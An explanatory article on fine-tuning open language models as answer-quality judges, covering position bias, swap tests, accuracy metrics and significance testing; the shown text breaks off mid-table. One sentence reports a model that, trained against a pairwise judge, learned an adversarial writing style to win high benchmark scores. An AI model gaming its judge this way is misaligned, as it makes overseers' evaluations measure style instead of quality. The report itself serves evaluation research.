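# Fine-Tuning Open Language Models as Judges of Answer Quality, and Comparing Them with the Base Model

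## What a language-model judge is and why people fine-tune one

A language-model judge is a language model used to assess the quality of answers written by other models or humans. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, so when it is given a question, the likely continuation is an answer. Developers of chat assistants often need to know which of two versions answers better, but open-ended requests, such as writing a travel blog post or explaining inflation to a child, have no answer key. Human readers can compare the answers, but this takes time and money. Developers therefore put the question and the answers into a prompt and ask a strong model which answer is better. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Among first-turn comparisons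 that neither side called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85%, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%.

They also printed a case in which it goes wrong. The question asked for business etiquette norms in Japan, and GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B answered with fairly similar lists covering bowing, business cards, punctuality, gifts and table manners. With GPT-3.5's list in first place, GPT-4 picked it as more detailed, citing its advice on dress code and language. After the researchers swapped the two lists, GPT-4 picked Vicuna's as more detailed, citing its advice on titles and eye contact. Each list does contain the points GPT-4 credited it with, so someone who read only one of the judgements would have found nothing wrong with it.

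This tendency to prefer the answer in a particular position is called position bias, and a swap test checks for it by having the judge compare the same pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) ran swap tests on 80 questions. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT's own answers on 2.5% of the questions when Vicuna's answer came first and on 82.5% when it came second. GPT-4 favoured the first answer instead, and its verdict changed with the order on 46.3% of the pairs. That figure fell to 5% when Vicuna's opponent was the much weaker Alpaca-13B, so order matters most when the answers are close in quality. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still found position bias in recent judges that handle images as well as text, though the degree varied widely between models.

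### Verdicts, scores and reward models

The judge's decision is its verdict: first answer, second answer, sometimes a tie. The judgement is the whole output, meaning the verdict together with any written reasons. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write this down compactly as

(Q, R₁, R₂) → (C, V)

where Q is the question, R₁ and R₂ are the two answers in the order shown, C is the written explanation (which may be missing) and V is the verdict. A swap test runs the judge again on (Q, R₂, R₁) and checks whether V still points to the same answer.

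A judge model can choose between two answers, which is pairwise judging, or assess one answer alone, which is pointwise judging. A pointwise judge gives the answer a score, say from 1 to 10, or a yes or no against some criterion. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a listwise form for three or more answers at once. Pairwise judging requires many more judgments as the number of models being compared grows. Ten models need ten pointwise scores per question but 45 pairwise comparisons, or 90 if each pair is judged in both orders. Pointwise judging avoids the effects of answer order, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences between answers, and that absolute scores probably shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. Singh and colleagues describe pairwise judging as the dominant practice.

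Judges are related to an older kind of model, the reward model, which reads a question and an answer and outputs only a number. Developers use that number to train another model, reinforcing the answers that score well. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) contrast this "scalar" kind with a generative reward model, which writes a critique and then its verdict. A generative reward model is a judge. A pointwise judge may also end with a number, but it writes the number as text and can first give reasons that a person can check. The distinction is a little unclear in practice, because the judge that Zheng and colleagues trained output only one of three labels (A, B or tie), with no reasons.

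### What "base model" means here

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of examples of one task to adjust its weights for that task. The base model is the exact checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, from which judge training starts.

The term "base model" is misleading because many writers reserve it for a raw pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text and has not been trained to follow instructions. Zheng and colleagues use it this way for LLaMA-13B, which they trained further on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT to make Vicuna-13B. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) then took the Vicuna chat models as the "base models" for its judge. In this second usage, a base model is whatever model the fine-tuning starts from. This is the usage that matters for judges, since most of them start from a chat model. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and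 colleagues, 2023) started from Llama-2-Chat, and *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, lists Llama-2-13b-chat as the origin of another early judge, Auto-J. *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is an exception, since its judge was tuned from raw LLaMA.

The fair baseline for a fine-tuned Vicuna judge is the same Vicuna checkpoint before judge training. Vicuna is a chat model, so it can already judge answers to some extent when prompted. Comparing the judge with raw LLaMA would count everything Vicuna learned as a chat model as an effect of judge training.

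That training usually uses preference records, each containing a question, a better answer (the "chosen" answer) and a worse one (the "rejected" answer). Zheng and colleagues took theirs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. These votes don't come with reasons, so if the judge is to write reasons as well, the reasons in its training data usually come from a teacher model, a stronger model whose judgements serve as training examples. GPT-4 was the teacher for JudgeLM. The judge can learn the teacher's faults, including position bias, along with its skill.

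### The case for training a judge, and the doubt

Anyone can prompt a strong closed model, one that a company runs on its own servers, to judge answers. In 2023, the reason to train an open model instead was largely money. Kim and colleagues estimated that using GPT-4 to evaluate four model variants at four sizes, on 1,000 test items, would cost more than $2,000. JudgeLM's smallest version judged 5,000 pairs of answers in three minutes on eight A100 graphics processors. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) makes a newer version of the argument for software agents in which a judge must approve each step, since a remote judge adds a fee and a delay every time.

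Privacy is another reason, since using a remote judge means sending it the questions and answers. A company can also change the model behind a name, so last year's scores may no longer be reproducible, while an open judge stored on one's own disk stays the same. Zheng and colleagues note that the Japan example came from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and that later versions may not reproduce it.

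Judges also supply the training signal for other models, as Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, point out, and a training run calls its judge again and again. This use raises the price of a bad judge as well as a slow one. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a model that trained against a pairwise judge reached high scores on a public benchmark by learning an adversarial way of writing, one that wins over judges. (Training with the pairwise judge also took about six times as long as with a pointwise one.)

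Finally, a user may want a judge that applies their own criteria. Zangooei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on six yes-or-no criteria, including whether an answer contains invented facts and whether it reads as AI-written. Training raised the model's macro-F₁, a score out of 100 that gives yes and no cases equal weight, from 74.5 to 90.4. The best of three prompted commercial models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 78.6.

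That gain is large, but the small model had trained on items from the same datasets as the test, while the larger models, since superseded, had only a prompt. On the AI-written criterion, GPT 5.6 scored 35.9, far below even the untrained Qwen3-8B at 64.0, which looks more like the result of a different cutoff than a lack of ability. So the fine-tuned judge had probably learned, in part, the cutoff used in these datasets. That may be just what a company with its own criteria wants.

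The main reason to doubt fine-tuning is that it may teach a judge the format and habits of a dataset without improving its judgement. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, examined four judges from 2023 and concluded that fine-tuning had turned each into a "task-specific classifier overfitted to the fine-tuning data", strong on its own test set but well behind GPT-4 elsewhere. Su and colleagues found a similar problem with newer methods. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to judge mathematics raised its accuracy on mathematics from 86.6% to 96.4% but lowered its accuracy on safety questions from 71.9% to 68.9%. Singh and colleagues summarise work in which fine-tuned judges match larger prompted models and resist common biases better, but in their own experiments such judges lost accuracy on questions they had not trained on.

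Fine-tuning can fix a judge's output format, an effect that is easy to underrate. When Zheng and colleagues tried Vicuna-13B as a judge without further training, their software could not read between 22.5% and 78.8% of its outputs, depending on the prompt. Often the model had named the better answer in a plain sentence instead of giving the required code. After training on 20,000 Arena votes, it had no unreadable outputs because it could only choose one of three labels. Its consistency under the swap test, with their default prompt, rose from 15.0% to 65.0%.

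Even if every unreadable case had hidden a consistent verdict, the untrained model would have reached only 37.5%, so format accounts for less than half of that rise. The rest may not reflect better judgement. Each test pair consisted of two answers by the same model to the same question, which were often hard to tell apart, so a judge that had only learned to call more ties would do well. The paper reports that the trained Vicuna agreed with human votes 85.5% of the time when ties were excluded, but it compares that figure with random guessing, not with the untrained Vicuna.

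### From 2023 to 2026

The first open judges learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example outputs. PandaLM, released in June 2023, learned from GPT-3.5. JudgeLM and Prometheus followed in October and learned from GPT-4. JudgeLM compared pairs of answers, while Prometheus scored single answers against a written rubric. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) combined the two formats in one judge. Other researchers began to train on bad judgements as well as good ones, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a good output more likely relative to a bad one for the same input. In 2025 reinforcement learning became the main method. The judge writes several judgements of the same pair, and training reinforces those whose verdict matches the known label. J1, a 2025 judge, learned both pairwise and pointwise judging this way through group relative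 policy optimization (GRPO), which rewards each output according to how it compares with the others in its group. In September 2026 Hong and colleagues called reinforcement learning on verdict correctness the dominant approach. They objected that such a reward gives no direct guidance on which criteria the judge should apply, and that it makes no use of the reasons human annotators often give for their votes. Several judges from 2026 try to reward or teach more than the correct verdict. The last training stage of *FairJudge* (2026) rewards judgements that stay stable across evaluation settings. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes training on pairs that contain a deliberately misleading feature and rewarding the judge for recovering the correct preference.

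### Two questions for the comparison

A judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, as an early experiment that changed only the prompt showed. Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples of good judgements to GPT-4's prompt. Its consistency under the swap test rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with human votes stayed about the same. GPT-3.5's consistency also rose, from 46.2% to 55.0%, but its bias shifted from the first answer to the second. Without the examples, it favoured the first answer in 50.0% of cases and the second in 1.2%; with them, it favoured the first in 16.2% and the second in 28.7%. Measuring only how often it favoured the first answer would have wrongly suggested that the bias was gone.

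Order is only one of the things that can sway a judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the dominant bias in the recent models it tested was towards formatting and style. This bias was strong enough that differences in layout might outweigh differences in quality when the two models being judged are close. A comparison of a fine-tuned judge with its base model therefore needs separate evidence on whether the fine-tuned judge picks the better answer more often, and whether it is swayed less by order, length, formatting and other things that should not matter.

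## How to measure accuracy and balance in a judge's verdicts

A swap test, which shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders, can provide evidence of both accuracy and balance if someone has already marked the better answer in each pair. Even without such labels it exposes errors, because a judge that picks a different answer after the swap must be wrong in at least one of the orders, whichever answer is better. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) audited four judges this way, without human ratings. Labels are still needed to tell whether a stable verdict is correct.

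When each pair has a label and is judged in both orders, it falls into one of five groups. The invented counts below show how a base model and the judge fine-tuned from it might do on the same 200 pairs.

| Outcome | What the judge did in the two orders | Base model | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right twice | Picked the better answer both times | 70 | 116 |
| Wrong twice | Picked the worse answer both times | 20 | 36 |
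| First slot twice | Picked whichever answer came first | 90 | 22 |
| Second slot twice | Picked whichever answer came second | 10 | 18 |
| Tie or unreadable | Named no clear winner in at least one order | 10 | 8 |

Zheng and colleagues printed a similar breakdown in 2023, with columns for consistent verdicts, bias toward the first slot, bias toward the second slot, and errors. They did not divide the consistent verdicts into right and wrong. With that division, one set of counts can measure accuracy as well as balance:

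| Measure | How to compute it | Base model | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-slot share | Verdicts for the first slot, out of all verdicts on pairs with a winner in both orders | 71% | 51% |
| Position consistency | Right twice plus wrong twice, out of all pairs | 45% | 76% |
| Signed position effect | First slot twice minus second slot twice, out of all pairs | +40 points | +2 points |
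| Consistent accuracy | Right twice, out of all pairs | 35% | 58% |
| Order-averaged accuracy | Right twice, plus half of the slot and tie groups, out of all pairs | 62.5% | 70% |
| Accuracy among consistent pairs | Right twice, out of right twice plus wrong twice | 78% | 76% |

A consistent pair gives one verdict to each slot, because the preferred answer appears first once and second once. The base model's 90 consistent pairs therefore contribute 90 first-slot verdicts, and its 90 "first slot twice" pairs contribute 180, so its first-slot share is 270 out of 380 verdicts.

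Order-averaged accuracy is the expected accuracy when a judge sees each pair once, in a random order. If the judge picks the first-listed answer in both orders, it is right in one and wrong in the other, so its expected score on that pair is exactly half. Giving half credit for ties and unreadable verdicts is only a convention.

### Where the gain comes from

Consistent accuracy rises by 23 points, and order-averaged accuracy by only 7.5. The two differ because the base model was already half right on the 100 pairs where it followed a slot. Consistent accuracy gives it nothing for them. Order-averaged accuracy gives it half, and a little algebra reduces that measure to the margin between right and wrong:

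order-averaged accuracy = ½ + (right twice − wrong twice) / (2 × all pairs)

The margin grows from 50 pairs to 80, which is an improvement, but a much smaller one than 70 to 116 suggests.

A net 62 pairs left the slot and tie groups. The right-twice group grew by 46 and the wrong-twice group by 16, so about 74% of the net gain in consistent verdicts was correct. This is close to the base model's 78% on the pairs it already judged consistently. The simplest reading is that the fine-tuned judge is about as good as before at telling a better answer from a worse one, and that answer order now changes its verdict less often.

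How much this helps depends on how someone uses the judge. If they want one verdict per pair, the gain is 7.5 points. If they filter data by discarding every pair on which the judge's verdicts conflict, they keep 90 pairs with the base model and 152 with the fine-tuned judge, and the proportion of mistakes is about the same in each set.

If a test always puts the better answer in the same position, that position can determine which judge scores higher. With the better answer always first, the base model would get at least 160 of the 200 pairs right and the fine-tuned judge at most 146, so the training would appear to have done harm. With the better answer always second, the base model would get at most 90 right and the fine-tuned judge at least 134. This can easily happen by accident, because the labels in RewardBench, a widely used benchmark of chosen and rejected answers, all point to the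 first position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, therefore randomised the order before testing judges on it.

The last row of the table is the easiest to misread. Accuracy among consistent pairs stays near 77%, but it covers 90 pairs for the base model and 152 for the fine-tuned judge. The order of the answers affects verdicts most when the answers are close in quality, so the base model's 90 pairs are probably easier. Similar accuracy on a larger and harder set could mean that the fine-tuned judge has improved overall, or that it has become worse on the easy pairs and better on the hard ones. A fairer comparison would use only the pairs that both models judge consistently, or a measure that covers all 200.

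*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had this problem to a large degree when measuring how far judges favour answers from models of their own family. The effect was 6.7 percentage points over all pairs and 21.1 over consistent pairs alone. The paper does not call the larger number a corrected estimate, because selecting pairs by how the judges behaved changed both the set of pairs and the mix of judges. Qwen supplied many more consistent pairs than Gemma.

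### Other definitions of the same measures

Papers on position bias use overlapping names for slightly different quantities, so comparing their numbers requires checking the definitions first. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) proposed three measures in *Judging the Judges* and tested 15 judges on two benchmarks, with more than 150,000 judgements in all. A 2026 paper on formatting bias has the same name.

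They measure repetition stability by asking the judge exactly the same thing three times per question. For each question they take the share of runs that gave the most common verdict, then average over questions. With three runs and two possible verdicts, at least two runs always agree, so even a judge tossing a coin would average 75%, and a score of 80% would be poor.

Their position consistency is the same as the measure above, except that a tie in both orders counts as consistent. Preference fairness looks more complicated. They count the inconsistent pairs that lean to the first slot (pcn, the primacy count) and to the second (rcn, the recency count), and they multiply each count by its own share of the inconsistent pairs:

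raw fairness = rcn × rcn/(rcn + pcn) − pcn × pcn/(rcn + pcn)

The numerator is a difference of squares, so the expression reduces to rcn − pcn. They then rescale it to run from −1, where the judge always picks the first slot, to +1, where it always picks the second. If those two extremes set the scale, preference fairness is the signed position effect with its sign reversed, and the invented judges would score −0.40 and −0.02. The one remaining difference is that preference fairness counts a judge as leaning to the first slot if it picks that slot in one order and calls a tie in the other, whereas the five-group table puts that pair with the ties.

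Shi and colleagues also found that the direction of a judge's preference could change from task to task. A signed effect near zero may therefore result from opposite preferences cancelling out, such as for the first slot on coding questions and the second on essays. Computing the effect separately for each type of question guards against this.

The direction of the position effect can also depend on the prompt. Zarei and colleagues asked judges to compare two summaries of a news article, placing the article either before or after the summaries. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first slot twice on 52.3% of pairs and the second slot twice on 1.0%. With the article last, the figures were 7.2% and 25.5%. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the favoured slot was the one next to the article. A signed position effect therefore describes a judge with a particular prompt,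 and a fine-tuned judge that looks balanced in the layout it trained on might not be balanced in another.

Norman and colleagues use the distance between the first-slot share and one half, |P(A) − 0.5|, which would be 0.21 for the invented base model and 0.01 for the fine-tuned judge. This is convenient for ranking many judges, but it doesn't show which slot a judge favors. If training shifted a judge from favoring the first slot to favoring the second equally strongly, the value would stay the same.

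They also object to raw agreement with human labels, because some agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Across 21 judges on MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement, so a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement probably explains only part of this gap, since 85% agreement with two equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.70. The raw agreement figures also leave out pairs that humans called ties, which are hard for a judge to match.

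Correcting for chance is simple in a complete swap test. The better answer comes first exactly half of the time, so chance agreement is 50% whichever position the judge favours. After the correction, order-averaged accuracy is 2 × 0.625 − 1 = 0.25 for the base model and 0.40 for the fine-tuned judge.

All of these measures treat a narrow preference the same as a strong one. If a judge gives answer X a 55% chance of being better in one order and 45% in the other, that counts as a contradiction, just as a change from 95% to 5% would. For judges that give probabilities or graded scores, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares the two orders using mean absolute error and mean squared error, which gives large swings more weight. In its pairwise experiments, judging without written reasoning always lowered the squared error, reflecting fewer extreme swings,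 but sometimes raised the absolute error, which is the average size of a swing.

### Balance without judgement

A judge can be balanced but useless. A judge that tosses a coin for every verdict would put 50 of 200 pairs in each of the first four groups. Its signed position effect would be zero and its first-slot share would be 50%, both better than the fine-tuned judge's. Its position consistency would be 50%, better than the base model's 45%. Only the accuracy measures would show that it is useless, with a consistent accuracy of 25% and an order-averaged accuracy of 50%.

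A judge that always says "tie" also favors neither position. Its position consistency is 100% by the definition of Shi and colleagues, but zero by the stricter one used here, which requires the same winner in both orders. In practice, Falcon 40B called a tie in 88.5% of its verdicts, which is partly why Awuni and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. The judges they kept averaged 3.4%. A judge that always picks the longer answer would have a position consistency near 100% and no signed effect, even though it considers only length.

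For the same reason, any comparison should report ties separately. Zarei and colleagues let GPT-5-mini call two summaries equal. In one layout, the share of pairs on which it picked the same slot in both orders fell from 27.1% to 12.8%. But on another 26.4% of pairs it called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other, so total disagreement between the orders rose to 39.2%. The most consistent procedure they tested combined the tie option with a written analysis of each summary beforehand. It cut disagreement in all eight settings, but the judges named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of comparisons and called a tie both times on more than half. Zarei and colleagues recommend reporting the share of comparisons with the same winner in both orders, or "winner coverage", next to any disagreement rate.

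A judge can also be repeatable without being balanced. One that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict on every run. Norman and colleagues found milder cases among real judges. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for self-agreement across repeated runs, yet both had a first-slot share more than ten percentage points from 50%. Qwen 3 8B was the most position-biased of all 21 judges.

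### Telling indecision from slot-following

A judge may contradict itself because it follows a slot, or because it can hardly tell the answers apart and wavers. Awuni and colleagues derive a limit on how much wavering can explain. Suppose that a judge slightly prefers one answer for its content, and picks that answer with probability p each time, regardless of order. It contradicts itself when it picks the preferred answer in one order and the other answer in the other order. This can happen in two ways, so

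reversal rate = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The largest possible value is 50%, at p = ½, when the judge has no preference at all. Mixing easy pairs with hard ones cannot raise it, since each pair is subject to the same limit. Now suppose instead that the judge ignores content and picks the first slot with probability q. It contradicts itself whenever it picks the same slot twice:

reversal rate = q² + (1 − q)²

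This is never below 50%. Inconsistent judgments of content alone therefore cannot explain a reversal rate clearly above 50%, and the order of the answers must cause some of the reversals.

In the experiment, four open models judged pairs of answers to 194 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. The reversal rate was 42.1% for Qwen, 47.3% for Llama, 53.4% for Yi and 78.8% for Gemma. If Gemma chose by position alone, its rate would correspond to picking the first answer about 88% of the time. Llama and Qwen are below the 50% limit, so the test can't show whether they are wavering or have a mild position bias.

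The signed position effect can help with such judges. Wavering should produce as many "first slot twice" pairs as "second slot twice" pairs, since each has probability p(1 − p). The invented base model reversed on 100 of the 190 pairs with two clear verdicts, or 53%, which is too close to 50% to be conclusive in a sample of this size. But 90 of those reversals went to the first slot and 10 to the second, a split that wavering would almost never produce. The fine-tuned judge's split of 22 and 18 could easily come from wavering. The reversal rate is still useful because it can detect a judge that favors one slot on code and the other on essays, whose signed effect may be zero.

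Allowing ties raises the limit to two thirds, because, as Ayyagari (2026) notes in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, two independent draws from three equally likely verdicts differ that often. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model of the kind people often fine-tune. This rate exceeds two thirds, so the order of the answers must be affecting the model's verdicts. In the same test, Qwen3-4B was inconsistent on 44.4% of pairs, which is below the limit and so doesn't show whether order affects its verdicts.

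### Whether the difference is larger than chance

The 200 pairs are a sample, and another 200 would give somewhat different counts. The Wilson interval is a good way to put a range around a single percentage. For an observed share p out of n pairs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The base model's consistent accuracy of 35% has a Wilson interval from 28.7% to 41.8%, and the fine-tuned judge's 58% has one from 51.1% to 64.6%. The simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives similar results here but fails with small samples and with shares near 0% or 100%. If an answer wins none of five comparisons, the textbook formula gives a range from 0% to 0%, while Wilson's gives 0% to over 40%. Ayyagari uses this case to argue that five repeats provide little information about a single item.

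These intervals do not overlap, but checking for overlap is the wrong test in general. Both models judged the same pairs, and a pair that is easy for one is usually easy for the other. Comparing separate intervals ignores this and hides real differences. McNemar's test uses the pairing, and it needs one more piece of information, which is how many individual pairs changed. Suppose that 60 pairs joined the right-twice group after training and 14 left it, for the net gain of 46. The other 126 pairs did not change status, so they say nothing about which judge is better. If training had made no difference, a changed pair would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The test statistic is

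(|60 − 14| − 1)² / (60 + 14) = 45² / 74 = 27.4

where the −1 is a small correction for using whole numbers. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would give a value as high as 27.4 less than once in a million tries. The 14 losses deserve attention too, since reading them is a quick way to find out what the judge has forgotten. Had there been 100 gains and 54 losses, the net gain would still be 46 pairs, but the statistic would fall to 13.1.

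A paired bootstrap suits order-averaged accuracy better than McNemar's test, which needs a yes or no for each pair and so can't handle half credits. The bootstrap draws 200 pairs at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and computes the difference between the two judges on that draw. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences is the 95% confidence interval. For the invented data, a rough calculation that treats the two judges' scores as independent gives an interval of 0.6 to 14.4 points for the 7.5-point gain. Accounting for the pairing would probably narrow it. Still, the evidence that the fine-tuned judge is more accurate is far weaker than the evidence that it is more consistent.

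Estimates of balance are also uncertain. The fine-tuned judge's signed position effect of +2 points has a margin of about 6 points either way, so 200 pairs cannot rule out a lean of +8. Pairs that share a question are not independent, so the resampling should draw whole questions instead of pairs. Awuni and colleagues, who had six pairs per prompt, resampled by prompt.

### How often judges contradict themselves on identical input

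A claimed gain must also exceed the variation between repeated runs of the same judge. Developers usually try to remove this variation by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Ayyagari tested this by having four commercial judges, each held to one version at temperature zero, repeat the same comparisons ten times. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different verdicts on 0.13% of comparisons, and two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro differed on 4.9%. The highest rate was 9.7%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.

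Most comparisons got the same verdict in every run. Gemini's verdict changed on one in eight of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. That rate was similar for the other judges (34% to 40%), so the judges differed mainly in how often their verdicts changed. Ayyagari did not prevent the provider from storing and reusing earlier outputs, so the true rates may be higher.

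Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found more instability at temperature 1. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the same judge's majority verdict for that pair. As in Ayyagari's experiment, the rate varied widely between questions. The median was 4% or 6%, depending on the judge, but more than a quarter of the questions were above 20%. At temperature zero, the average rate was 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

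The two papers' percentages are not directly comparable because Ayyagari counts how often two runs disagree, while Yagubyan counts how often a run departs from the majority. If 14% of runs depart from the majority on a question, two randomly chosen runs disagree about 24% of the time. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers between trials, so some of the changes may be due to position bias rather than noise. The answers were deliberately close in quality, which makes this a hard test.

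If a judge changes 5% of its verdicts from one run to the next, about 20 of the 400 verdicts in a swap test on 200 pairs will change. Even if each change moved a different pair into or out of the right-twice group, random moves would mostly cancel out, and the total would rarely shift by more than nine pairs, or 4.5 points. The invented gain of 46 pairs is far larger than that, but a reported gain of three points might be only noise. Running the base model's whole swap test several times before any training shows directly how much its scores move. Ayyagari suspects, without having shown it, that the noise comes from how a provider groups requests and spreads them across machines. Open models have an advantage here, because someone running a judge on their own hardware can control at least part of that process.

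Repeating runs has limits. In Yagubyan's data, one run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 runs to reach 95%. If every run shows the answers in the same order, a majority vote reduces random variation but not position bias, so a second run is more useful with the order reversed. For comparing overall scores, adding pairs usually helps more than adding runs. Ayyagari's main judge put the same models in its top one, top three and top five on all ten runs, even though its verdicts changed between runs, and most of the uncertainty about neighbouring ranks came from having only 500 prompts.

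The two models being compared should share the same prompt, temperature and length limit, because some apparent noise comes from differences in set-up. When Yagubyan reworded the judging prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of Gemini's verdicts were unreadable because its rambling output hit the length limit. Forcing the output into a fixed format removed nearly all of these failures. Doing the same for a base model keeps format errors from making its judgement look worse than it is.

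### Balance in pointwise scoring

A pointwise judge has no second answer to swap, so the first check is how it uses its scale. In Ayyagari's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a set of MT-Bench answers an average score of 9.58 out of 10, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers an average of 7.64. A change in a judge's average score after fine-tuning is therefore not evidence about the quality of the answers, and it may only mean that the judge has learned the scoring habits in its training data. The spread of the scores matters more, because a judge that gives nearly every answer a 9 can barely separate better answers from worse ones.

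Labelled pairs work here too. For each pair, one can count whether the better answer got the higher score, the lower score or the same score. The equal scores need reporting separately, for the same reason as ties do, since a judge that gives every answer a 9 never ranks a pair wrongly. (Whether a model's scores agree with its own pairwise verdicts is another matter.)

Scores are also noisy. In Yagubyan's experiment, 44.7% of the variation in scores came from the judge giving the same answer different scores on different runs. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way on the ten-point scale, so the margin for the difference between two scores was about 1.7 points. A single 8 for one answer and a single 9 for another therefore do not show that the second is better. The average gaps between the competing answers were even smaller, at 0.19 and 0.36 points.

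The order of the score options can still matter in pointwise judging. Many pointwise prompts include a rubric that lists each score with a description, from "Score 1" to "Score 5". In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out that this is in effect a multiple-choice question, and they tested whether judges prefer options in particular places on the list. The highest score usually comes last, so a judge might often pick the last option simply because the answers are good. To separate the effect of place from that of quality, they had every answer judged under ten orders of the same five options. Five orders rotate the list forwards (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on) and five rotate it backwards. Each score appears in each place exactly twice, so a judge that uses only the descriptions should pick each place 20% of the time.

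Most did not. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last place 31.4% of the time and the first place 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B leaned the other way, with 27.8% for the first place and 16.8% for the last, and its larger sibling GPT-OSS-120B was nearly even. To test such results, Xu and colleagues use the chi-square statistic, which adds up how far the counts are from equal. Chi-square grows with the number of judgements, so a tiny lean becomes "significant" in a large enough test. To compare the strength of the bias they convert it to Cramér's V:

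V = √(χ² / (N(n − 1)))

Here N is the number of judgements and n is the number of options. V is 0 when the judge picks every position equally often and 1 when it always picks the same position. Averaged over the datasets, V was 0.114 for Gemma-3-27B with five options and 0.019 for GPT-OSS-120B.

The order of the options often changed which answer ranked first, even though those values seem small. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt, once with scores averaged over the ten orders and once with scores averaged over ten runs in the usual order. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. For GPT-OSS-120B, the range was 21% to 38%. Individual scores can shift even when the average lean is near zero, and when answers have close scores, a small shift can change which one ranks first.

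When a prompt asks for several scores at once, such as coherence and fluency, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Moving a criterion to another place in the list changed its average score by as much as 0.80 points on a five-point scale. A judge can therefore pass the test for option order and still be sensitive to the order of the criteria.

Most comparisons need fewer than ten orders of the options. For the judges whose agreement with human ratings improved, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement and five gave 85%, and random orders did about as well as the carefully balanced set. Running one fixed order ten times gave only 8% of the improvement. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options made almost no difference. Averaging over orders mainly helped judges that started with a strong bias, and it did not always bring scores closer to human ratings.

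The base and fine-tuned models should score the same answers, with the score options listed in the same few orders. Reporting results for the usual order separately also helps. A judge trained only on rubrics running from 1 to 5 may do badly on a shuffled list because it has never seen one, and that would matter little to someone who always uses the standard list.

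## How the unmodified model judges

Before training a judge, one needs a baseline record of how the base model judges the pairs that will later test the fine-tuned judge. The base model's measured accuracy depends on the wording of the prompt, the verdicts the prompt allows, the temperature, and how the scorer treats output that names no winner. Changing these can move the figure by ten points or more without changing the model's weights. In an extreme case from *JudgeBench*, a working chat model appears almost unable to judge.

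### A chat model that scored 7%

The benchmark has 350 pairs of answers to hard questions: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one correct and one wrong, so writing style reveals little about which is correct. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, for 700 trials. A pair counts as right if the judge picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. Choosing a different answer in each order counts as wrong, and so does calling two ties.

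The researchers tested whether Prometheus 2 7B judges better than the model it came from, which they name as Mistral-7B-v0.1-Instruct. They gave the Mistral model two prompts. Under the "Vanilla" prompt, the judge must pick the better answer, with no explanation and no tie option. Under the "Arena-Hard" prompt, it must write its own answer to the question, analyse the two candidates and then choose among five verdicts, one of which is a tie. The table also includes two judges from the company Skywork, discussed below.

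| Judge and prompt | Verdicts in 700 trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
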